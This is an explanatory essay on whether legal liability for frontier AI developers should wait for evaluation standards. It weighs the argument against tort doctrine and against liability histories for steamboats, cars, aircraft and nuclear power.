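# Should liability for AI developers wait until evaluation standards exist?

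## What the argument claims, and the legal terms it uses

Liability for AI developers is the legal duty of companies that build AI models to pay for harm that their models cause or that the companies failed to prevent. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and harm that someone other than the developer causes with them. Misuse is when a person breaks the developer's rules by using the model to do something like write a computer worm or plan an attack. Misappropriation is when a thief copies the model, especially its weights (the numbers that make it work), and runs it outside the developer's control.

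Some legislators, analysts and companies hold that it is too early to make developers pay for such harm. They say the risk must first become measurable, and somebody must write down what a careful developer does. Others reply that courts made people pay for the damage done by new machines long before technical standards for those machines existed. The two sides argued in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and they still disagree.

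Much of the debate concerns evaluations and standards. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A standard is a written, checkable specification, issued by a recognised body, of a test, result or practice.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument for waiting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer should be liable only for failing to meet a standard.
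2. A workable standard needs a reliable way of measuring the risk.
3. Measurement of misuse and misappropriation risk is immature.
4. Liability should therefore wait until the measurement is reliable and the standards exist.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, set out nearly every step of the argument in a letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a model could cause catastrophic harm, yet the California bill based its liability provisions on guidance that nobody had written. She called such requirements "premature" and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She assumed the first premise, that a duty cannot serve its purpose without an agreed test, and did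 not defend it.

The premise about measurement has solid support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but a failure shows only that the testers' prompts, tools and budget did not get it to succeed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said in July 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power a model may use during a test changes its measured capability. So there is no test that could certify compliance with a rule of the form "do not release a model that can do X".

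The argument is weaker in its use of the word "standard", which can mean two things. In law, a "standard of care" is the level of caution that a court expects, and in most areas of life nobody has written that level down in advance. For example, a motorist can drive too fast for the conditions on a road with no posted limit. If the first premise refers to a standard of care, it correctly describes much of existing law but gives no reason to wait for a written specification. If it refers to a written specification, the argument still needs a reason why courts cannot judge AI developers without one, as they judge drivers.

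According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, reasonableness works well as a test where a community shares norms and less well where opinion is divided. The analysis cites the long and fruitless efforts to define "reasonable" software development. Freedman, of the organisation Fathom, worries that a jury might have to reconstruct what a developer did and did not do ten years earlier to foresee a risk, MeriTalk reports. The legal scholar Yoo says one use of standards is to give people a basis for judging afterwards how a system performed. These points show that liability works better with standards, but not that it cannot work without them.

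Not everyone who accepts the premise about measurement accepts the conclusion. The AI company Anthropic (2024), writing about the same bill two weeks before Lofgren, called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that the state should not prescribe safety measures or punish companies for choosing the wrong ones. It also proposed that a developer should share liability if shortcomings in its safety plan materially contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic thus shared Lofgren's doubt about measurement, but it asked only for the removal of most of the enforcement that comes before any harm, not for the whole bill to wait.

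### The airplane under construction

The argument for waiting is that holding developers liable now is like judging an airplane while it is still being built. This comparison can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions.

An AI system still in development can be compared to an unfinished airplane. If the airplane is in the hangar with half the wing missing and nobody on board, waiting to judge it does little harm. An inspector couldn't say anything useful about how it will fly, and it will have changed by next month. If it is already flying passengers while engineers are still fitting parts, inspection is just as hard, but the difficulty is now a reason for the operator to take more care, and somebody has to bear the loss if a part falls off.

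Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported both readings in his July 2023 testimony, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He compared coming AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed or misused, and said the science of testing the models was in its infancy. That fits the comparison to an aircraft still in the hangar. But he added that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviours without first deploying it broadly to users, "which is what creates the risk", much like finding an aircraft's faults with passengers aboard. In that statement he called for mandatory testing before release and public money for research on measurement, but he did not propose liability. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified beside him, asked for "liability incentives that bolster safety". By June 2026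 Amodei had moved further from the hangar comparison, writing that the risks were "now clearly here" and that frontier models should go through technical testing as airplanes do.

Another difficulty with the hangar reading is that a model can do damage before its release. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, only to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. No customer has used the model, and the people harmed never agreed to any risk.

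### Negligence, reasonable care and the alternatives

Most of the law at issue is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Its usual rule is negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent, but one who was driving slowly and attentively when a cyclist swerved out from behind a van probably is not. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, says the prospect of paying compensation gives drivers a reason not to speed or text, and to skip unnecessary trips.

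Reasonable care means the precautions that a court finds a prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. A prudent driver in heavy rain slows down and turns on the headlights, but doesn't have to stay at home. Similarly, developers under a reasonable-care rule "don't have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution", according to Accountable AI's *SB 1047*. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, states that a company is generally liable if it knew or should have known of the danger its product posed.

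Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The policy analyst Dean Ball gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*: if a neighbour's dog gets through the fence and damages a car, the neighbour pays, however good the fence was. American courts apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area.

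Pre-harm enforcement means penalties or orders for breaking a safety rule when no one has yet been harmed. A speeding ticket is a common example. Any fine goes to the state because there is no victim to compensate.

A safe harbour is legal protection for those who follow a stated standard. Some places, for instance, protect a bar that serves an underage customer if its staff checked an identity card and the forgery was convincing. Following the rules gives less protection in ordinary negligence law. Courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for a finding of reasonable care, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, so a company can obey every rule and still lose. Fathom, for example, proposes a safe harbour in which independent bodies would certify developers who meet a "heightened standard of care", and the certificate would protect them in tort cases.

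### What a court has to know: the Hand formula

Lawyers often express reasonable care as an inequality, which the American judge Learned Hand set down in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been aboard was away. Was its owner at fault for leaving it unattended? Hand's answer was that a precaution is owed when

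B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Suppose a shop has a loose step. Repair costs $300, the chance that someone falls this year is 2 per cent, and a typical injury costs $40,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800, so the shop owes the repair. At a repair cost of $2,000 it would not.

Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. If the repair only halves the risk, it saves an expected $400, still more than $300. Rearranging the inequality gives P > B/L. For the step, B/L is 0.75 per cent, so a court has to decide only whether the repair lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, not whether it lowers it by one point or two. Hand never treated the formula as a calculation. He assigned no figures in the barge case, and two years later, in *Moisan v.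 Loftus*, he wrote that care was the only one of the three factors that could ever be estimated quantitatively, and that often even care could not be.

With AI misuse, P is how much one more safeguard or one more month of testing would have reduced the chance of serious harm. It depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how much the model adds to what they could do with other available means (its uplift), and how well the safeguard withstands their attempts. Immature evaluations leave all of these uncertain, and how much that matters in court depends on the liability rule.

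Under negligence, a court needs at least a rough estimate of P, the probability of harm, based on what the developer could have known at the time. Without a number, courts can look at precedent, expert opinion and industry custom, and they often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. The argument for waiting is strongest in fields with few settled customs, where courts have less of this evidence to use. Negligence can also discourage the measurement that supporters of the argument want to wait for. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating or documenting a risk for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff.

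Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to estimate P, the probability of harm. The harm has already happened, so the court asks whether the rule covers the activity, whether the activity caused the harm, and how large the loss was. The developer still has to estimate P when it decides how much to spend on safety, but it bears the cost of a wrong estimate. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that "all strict liability does is make AI developers pay for the harm they cause". A court does consider probability at an earlier stage if it has to decide whether frontier AI counts as abnormally dangerous. It then weighs the size of the risk, how far care could reduce it, how common the activity is, and its value to society. That is a judgement about a whole activity, and courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

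Whether pre-harm enforcement requires estimating a probability depends on how the duty is worded. An official can check whether a company has published a safety plan without knowing any probability. But a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model will not cause a catastrophe concerns P itself, and no accident has yet occurred from which to reason backwards. Under a safe harbour, whoever writes the standard must judge whether following it lowers the risk enough to justify protection. The court later checks only whether the developer complied.

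### Three meanings of "imposing liability"

When people say that it is too early to impose liability, they may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean a new statute that creates or widens a right to sue. One example is the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. According to Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, the bill would apply traditional product liability standards to AI developers and let individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue.

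People who make this argument may use "liability" to mean a duty that applies before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and maintain a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming In On AI*).

Or they may mean ordinary tort law, which already applies. Everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably endanger, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that a developer who is negligent in developing, storing or releasing a model may have to pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. Negligent storage could include failing to protect the model's weights from theft. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, told 80,000 Hours that the common law contains no rule that "if the harm is caused by a computer, then you're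 off the hook". In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Stone finds that her suit makes mostly the usual product liability claims, including negligence and strict liability for defective design. Four federal agencies take a similar position on the laws they enforce, writing in a joint statement quoted in NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices".

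A legislature that accepts the argument for waiting can postpone a new statute by not passing it. It can postpone pre-harm enforcement the same way, or by setting a later starting date. Ordinary tort law already applies whenever an injured person sues, so postponing it would require a new law protecting AI developers from liability, like the one Congress passed for online platforms in 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Anyone who proposes such a law has to explain why victims should bear the losses until standards exist.

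Plaintiffs may still lose even though tort law applies. Ball notes elsewhere in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that software has mostly escaped the liability rules that bind other industries. Few if any decided cases concern general-purpose models. Courts may find a particular misuse unforeseeable, which usually ends the claim, and American states already disagree about whether gun makers are liable for shootings. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes current law as holding developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove in a field with few established precautions, so the lack of standards already tends to protect developers in negligence cases.

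## Steamboats, cars and early aircraft: liability before technical standards, 1838 to 1968

In the United States, steamboats, cars and aircraft all killed people for years before anybody wrote a binding national standard for their construction, but people injured by any of them could sue in the meantime. The lack of a standard protected steamboat owners much less after 1838, when Congress reversed the burden of proof. If a boiler burst and scalded a passenger, the owner now had to show that he and his crew had been careful, and the passenger no longer had to show what a careful owner would have done. The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits made these machines safer.

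### Steamboats

In 1830 the boiler of the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the Institute's work from 1831 to 1836, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The Institute's team disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure instead of causing the violent surge many people had expected.

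In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and on 7 July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. Section 13 made the bursting of a boiler "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, meaning enough to win unless the other side answered it. In *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co*, a steamer's cook had died in an explosion, and the trial court had told the jury that his side must prove its case by the weight of the evidence. The Ohio judges ordered a new trial because, under section 13, the plaintiff should win if the evidence on negligence was evenly balanced. New Brunswick enacted a similar presumption for injured passengers in 1839, according to the British North America Legislative Database.

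This rule was between ordinary negligence and strict liability. A careful owner could still avoid liability, but uncertainty about the cause of an explosion now counted against the owner.

The 1838 Act also required boiler inspections every six months but gave inspectors no test to apply. They certified their opinion that the boilers were "sound and fit for use" and collected five dollars from the owner. In March 1840 Ruggles, reporting for the Senate's commerce committee, wrote that some inspectors had signed certificates without going on board. He counted 272 known steamboat accidents in the United States, 103 of them boiler explosions, which had killed 886 people.

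One of the Act's few operating rules may have done harm. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped or face a $200 penalty. The Senate committee thought this could cause explosions, because the boiler lost water while its pumps were idle and the fire then overheated the bare metal. But part of the committee's explanation, in which overheated steam suddenly turned spray into vapour, closely resembled a theory that the Franklin Institute had disproved four years earlier. Congress had written a technical rule before it understood the machine, whereas the presumption of negligence did not depend on anyone having the right theory.

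In *Porée v. Cannon* (1859), Chief Justice Merrick ruled against a steamboat captain over an explosion, even though he conceded the "unsatisfactory state of science" on the subject. The steamboat *Louisiana* had exploded at New Orleans in November 1849 and killed an enslaved man working about thirty feet away on another boat. The woman who held him in slavery sued for his value. The captain's lawyers argued that recent experiments had found something explosive in boilers, "probably electricity", that no care could prevent. Merrick reasoned that well-built boilers in careful hands did not, as a rule, explode, and that the 1838 Act put the burden of proof on the defence in any case. The court also had evidence from engineers who examined the wreck, found a burnt-out joint and a bluish flue, and concluded that the water had run low.

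Owners could also be held liable when their boat had passed inspection. In *Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, which the US Supreme Court decided in its December 1853 term, a state inspector had approved the boat for 40 pounds of steam pressure and a federal inspector for 35. The owners said it was carrying 23 pounds when a boiler flue burst in June 1851. But the boat had been racing a rival to Benicia, where 25 to 50 passengers were waiting for the first boat to arrive, and a witness had seen the engineer run to the window ten or fifteen times to look at the boat behind. The Court held that the owners had not disproved negligence. It also gave up trying to define degrees of care in advance, because the care required was a question of fact that depended on circumstances "which the law cannot exactly define".

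In August 1852 the US Congress finally set technical standards for steamboat boilers. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it above its working pressure, to one and a half times that pressure for the high-pressure type. Manufacturers had to stamp their plates with the quality of the iron. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw local boards that licensed engineers and pilots. Owners had to pay in full for passengers' injuries that resulted from a breach of these rules or from defects they knew about.

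According to yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed 735 people from 1831 to 1838, before the first Act, or 0.246 for every million miles travelled by passengers and crew. From 1839 to 1852, under the first Act, they killed 1,557, a rate of 0.092. From 1853 to 1860, under the second, they killed 578, a rate of 0.028. For someone travelling 1,000 miles, the chance of dying in an explosion fell from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 11,000 and then to 1 in 36,000.

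Boats were becoming safer regardless of the 1838 and 1852 Acts, as builders improved boilers and pumps and ownership became more concentrated, so both Acts look successful if that trend is ignored. When Langlois and colleagues controlled for the trend and for the age and crowding of the fleet, the 1838 Act had no significant effect. The 1852 Act did, and their estimates imply that it cut the explosion rate by about 65 per cent. To check the date, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, and the effect disappeared.

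This is the best historical evidence for waiting. A liability rule without a standard had no detectable effect on safety, and a standard based on a physical test had a large one. But few people sued, partly because of attitudes to lawsuits at the time and partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, so this is a poor test of what liability can do. The finding of no effect also covers the whole 1838 Act, including its sham inspections, not just its liability rule, and 36 yearly observations could easily miss a modest effect.

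The steamboat record gives less support to two other parts of the argument. Early liability showed no sign of stifling the young industry, as passenger travel on the western rivers rose from 385 million miles in 1838 to 1,420 million in 1852. The standard was not held up by a lack of measurement either. The Franklin Institute had finished its experiments by 1836, France already had a detailed safety code, and Ruggles recommended the water-pressure test in 1840. Congress took another twelve years to require the test, so victims told to wait for the standard would have been waiting for Congress to act.

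Liability continued under the new standards. Courts went on using the presumption of negligence after the 1852 Act, which repealed only earlier provisions that it suspended or that were inconsistent with it, although Langlois and colleagues write that the Act dropped the presumption at the owners' urging. In *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881), a federal court in Louisiana treated an explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence. It also held that the boat's operators had been negligent in not having a boiler tested after replacing a burnt sheet of metal. By then the standard gave plaintiffs a second way to win. Not every device that officials adopted worked. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats a patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 Act as a failure of scientific technology.

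### Cars

Early car makers had a defence that did not depend on technical standards. In most cases, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer. For a car, that was the dealer, who was unlikely to be driving when a wheel broke.

New York's highest court ended that defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a maker must take care in making a product if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. No government standard set how strong a spoke had to be, but the court could still hold Buick liable because it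 had not carried out a simple inspection.

Courts in other states gradually adopted the rule, and by 1960 some had gone beyond negligence. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, New Jersey's highest court let a woman recover from Chrysler without proving negligence after the steering malfunctioned in a ten-day-old car.

Research on how crashes injure people mostly came after *MacPherson*. General Motors crash-tested a car against a barrier in 1934. Hugh DeHaven began a crash-injury project at Cornell in 1942, at first on aircraft, and Cornell turned to cars in the early 1950s. Congress provided for federal standards for brake fluid in 1962 and for seat belts in 1963. It did not pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covered the design of the whole car, until September 1966, when drivers had already been able to sue manufacturers under *MacPherson* for fifty years.

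The Act gave officials until 31 January 1967 to issue the first set of standards. They issued about twenty by the deadline, and most took effect on 1 January 1968. They could work that quickly because the Act told them to start from existing specifications, written by engineering societies and the government's purchasing office. This matters for comparisons between AI and car standards, such as Dean Ball's, because a legislature can order officials to adopt existing tests within five months but can't order a science to mature in that time.

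One of the first standards limits how far the steering column may move back towards the driver to five inches in a test crash into a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Erling Larsen suffered the kind of injury this rule addresses when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism of his 1963 Chevrolet Corvair back into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in, because crashing was not the car's intended use. A federal appeals court had accepted much the same argument in 1966, but another rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges reasoned that collisions, though not a car's intended use, are a frequent and foreseeable result of using one, so the maker must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of injury in a collision.

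Developers who say that misuse is not an intended use of their models are making an argument similar to the one General Motors lost in *Larsen*. The situations differ because most collisions are accidents and misuse is deliberate, but *Larsen* makes it hard to argue that a manufacturer is liable only for harm from uses it intended.

The timing of *Larsen* complicates the claim that liability always comes first. The court decided the case in March 1968, about ten weeks after most of the first federal standards took effect. Those standards did not apply to a 1963 car, and the court did not need them to find a duty, but the federal statute was already in place when it recognized this kind of claim. The judges concluded from the statute that Congress had meant it to supplement the common law. Section 108(c) provided that compliance with a federal safety standard "does not exempt any person from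 any liability under common law", so a manufacturer could pass every federal test and still lose in court. The US Supreme Court later narrowed that protection for plaintiffs. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal officials had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

Death rates don't settle whether liability or standards did more to make cars safer. According to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce, American car deaths fell from 0.182 per million vehicle miles in 1923–27 to 0.060 in 1957, a drop of two-thirds before any federal design standard. The rate fell only 8 per cent over the next ten years, to 0.055 in 1967, and then 39 per cent during the first decade of standards, to 0.034 in 1977. Better roads and emergency care probably explain part of the early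 decline, and the lower speed limits of 1974 part of the later one. The long decline before 1957 counts against the view that safety improves only once the government writes a specification, though the slow decade that followed suggests that lawsuits alone were not enough.

### Aircraft

Liability for flying predates the airplane. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a New York court heard a case against a balloonist who had landed in a vegetable garden. The balloon did some damage, and the crowd that broke in to help him and to look did much more. Although he had no control over the crowd, the court made him pay for all the damage because such a descent would ordinarily draw a crowd, and he could have predicted that.

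Legislatures took a similar approach to airplanes. A 1911 Connecticut law made aviators responsible for the injuries they caused, and Britain imposed strict liability for damage on the ground in 1920. In 1922 the commissioners who draft model laws for American states approved the Uniform Aeronautics Act. The act made an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for injury to people or property below, whether or not the owner had been negligent, unless the injured person's own negligence had contributed. About twenty states adopted it in some form. Passengers' claims stayed under ordinary negligence rules. This division makes sense because passengers, unlike people on the ground, have chosen to fly.

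Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915, and its engineers were soon running wind tunnels. But the federal government had no test of whether an airplane was fit to fly until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, which required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots and rate aircraft for airworthiness. The first regulations took effect at the end of that year. Europe had moved earlier, with a 1919 international convention that called for certificates of airworthiness.

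American states imposed their strictest rule on aviation when aircraft were least understood, and relaxed it as flying became common and its risks became manageable. The commissioners withdrew the Uniform Act in 1943, and most states have since moved to negligence for damage on the ground. Those who argue for waiting would reverse this order, imposing no liability until the risk is understood.

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that the airline was at fault when a passenger on an international flight died or was hurt. To escape liability, the airline had to prove that it had taken all necessary measures. In return, the Convention capped damages at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, later worth about $8,300, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The presumption resembled the one in the steamboat Act. The cap protected a young industry from ruinous claims, while injured passengers could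 still recover damages before the science was settled. In the United States, the airlines' death rate fell steeply during the 1930s, but certification, better aircraft, radio navigation and these liability rules were all present then, so the fall can't be credited to any one of them. Congress returned to protecting the industry in 1994, when it limited suits over older light aircraft.

### The tugboats without radios

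The best-known American case on missing standards concerns two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia when a storm sank two of the barges. Weather stations had broadcast warnings on 8 March, the day before the storm broke, and other tugs that heard them sheltered at the Delaware breakwater. The two tugs had no working radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the cargo owners argued in federal trial court in New York that this made the tugs unseaworthy, and they won.

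When the tugs' owner appealed in 1932, no rule required tugs to carry a radio receiver. The federal statute on ships' radios dealt with transmitters for calling help. Carrying receivers was not a general custom either. Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with sets, while the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. He still ruled against the owner. In the passage that Whitney reproduces, he wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

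*The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court can find a lack of care before anybody has written a standard. But the facts made it an easy case. A suitable receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and already on sale, and other tugs had shown within the previous day that it worked. Hand did not have to judge whether an untried device might have helped. A court could use the same reasoning against an AI developer that left out a cheap safeguard its competitors had already shown to be effective. The case would be much less helpful if experts disagreed about whether the safeguard worked at all.

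*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) extends the tugboat case to AI. It argues that voluntary documents such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology may already carry weight in negligence suits, because American courts consider what is reasonable and not merely what is common. That is plausible, since plaintiffs often cite voluntary codes as evidence. But the tugboat case establishes only that following custom is not a complete defence, so it doesn't make a voluntary code binding on a company that never adopted it.

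### The sequences compared, and where AI differs

| Industry | Liability | Measurement research | Binding technical standards | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats (US) | Ordinary negligence, then a presumption of negligence from 1838 | Franklin Institute, 1831–36 | Steamboat Act of 1852 | Explosion deaths per million person-miles: 0.246 in 1831–38, 0.092 in 1839–52, 0.028 in 1853–60 |
| Cars (US) | *MacPherson*, 1916; crash design in *Larsen*, 1968 | Barrier test, 1934; Cornell crash-injury work from 1942 | Brake fluid and seat belts under laws of 1962 and 1963; whole-car standards, 1967 | Deaths per million vehicle miles: 0.182 in 1923–27, 0.055 in 1967, 0.034 in 1977 |
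| Aircraft (US) | *Guille v. Swan*, 1822; Connecticut, 1911; Uniform Aeronautics Act, 1922 | National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, from 1915 | Regulations under the Air Commerce Act, from the end of 1926 | Steep fall in the airline death rate during the 1930s |

In every row, some form of liability came before binding standards for the whole machine. Whether measurement also came before liability varies. Research came before the steamboat presumption, which Congress passed two years after the Franklin Institute had finished its work.

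All three industries also had advantages that AI developers and their victims may lack. One was physical evidence of what caused an accident. When a boiler burst, engineers could inspect the colour of the flue, and MacPherson's lawyers had the broken wheel. If someone uses a model to help plan an attack, the developer's records may show what the model wrote but not how much it helped the attacker, and nobody can determine that from the wreckage.

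Accidents were also frequent, and each was small compared with a catastrophe. About eleven explosions a year occurred on the western rivers between the 1838 and 1852 Acts, which is why Langlois and colleagues could detect the effect of the 1852 Act in only eight years of data. If harms were rare and very large, courts would have few cases to learn from. But so would regulators, who might never have enough accident records to base a standard on.

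The losses were also limited. The deadliest boiler explosion in these records killed about 150 people, and many steamboat owners could not have paid for harm even on that scale. A duty to compensate has less influence on a company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. That is a reason for caps, insurance or safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, but waiting for a standard would not make companies any more able to pay.

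The biggest difference between steamboats and AI is the intent of the people who misuse them. Steamboat crews sometimes weighed down a safety valve to get more pressure, which the 1852 Act made a crime. The Act also let inspectors put one valve out of the crew's reach, a safeguard against misuse in much the sense AI developers mean. But an engineer who weighed down a valve wanted to win a race, and he was close enough to the boiler to be hurt if it exploded. Someone who uses a model to attack other people intends the harm and may be far from it.

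## Nuclear power, space launch and medical products: liability limited while risk was uncertain, 1957 to 2024

In a few industries, Congress limited liability or regulation before anyone could measure the risk well. It capped the liability of nuclear operators in 1957, moved most vaccine claims out of the ordinary courts in 1986, and in 2004 barred most rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft. Supporters of waiting can cite all three laws, though the nuclear and vaccine laws also set up funds to pay injured people. The spaceflight law came closest to simply postponing regulation. Congress meant its ban on rules to last eight years, and it will have lasted 23 if it ends on schedule in 2028.

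### Nuclear power: a cap set without a probability

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from an accident. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out unless it limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 2 September 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry the full $60 million of insurance. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the act capped liability at $560 million per accident. Hanson (2021), in *SECY-21-0072*, reviewed a draft history of the act while he chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

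Congress knew that an accident could cost far more than the cap. While considering the bill, its atomic energy committee asked for a study of the worst case, and Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a report known as WASH-740. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the report estimated that a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage, and the cap was 8 per cent of that sum.

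The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely such an accident was. They suggested about one in a million per reactor per year, but the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Congress had an estimate of the loss (L in the Hand formula) but little more than a guess at its probability (P).

In 1964 and 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to improve its estimates of the damage and likelihood of a major reactor accident. Because reactors had grown, the estimated losses rose to as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. A contractor working from the few years of operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which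 would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second method, which mixed data with judgement, gave a likelihood between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff called the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

WASH-1400, the first full study of the accident probabilities, came out in October 1975, eighteen years after the cap. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. His team used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps fail, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 demands. But if both pumps draw power through the same cable, the true figure may be much closer to the chance that the cable burns,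 and the estimate will miss this unless the analyst thinks to include the cable.

Critics attacked WASH-1400's data and its confident summary. A review committee praised the method in 1978 but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, and the commission disowned the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The study had been useful for finding weaknesses even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable. Evaluations of AI models may also reveal weaknesses long before anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If so, a court could use them in the meantime to consider whether a developer ignored a known weakness.

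Price-Anderson is therefore a poor precedent for postponing liability until risk can be measured. Congress could write the law without knowing the probability of an accident. It needed to know how much cover insurers would sell, and it could ask them.

### How the nuclear bargain changed

Congress first authorised the scheme for ten years and has kept renewing it, on different terms. In 1966 it made operators give up most of their legal defences in any accident that regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims of such an accident have to prove their injury, the amount of the loss and the link to the radiation, but not that anyone was careless. Congress therefore brought in something very close to strict liability nine years before the first full risk study, while keeping the cap. The change has had little use, because the NRC decided that even Three Mile Island did not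 qualify.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. Every operator of a large reactor had to promise to pay if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance covered. This pool grew as new reactors opened, and the government's coverage for large reactors ended when the eightieth was licensed in November 1982. The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

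| Year | Private insurance for the plant | Industry pool | Government layer | Cap per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | 80 reactors × $5 million = $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | 95 reactors × $158 million = $15.0 billion | None | $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge |

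The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near planned reactors had argued that the law took away their right to full damages without an adequate replacement. The Court held that the scheme was a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary tort law because it assured victims of a fund and spared them from proving fault. That reasoning offers little support for a law that would suspend claims against AI developers without providing a substitute.

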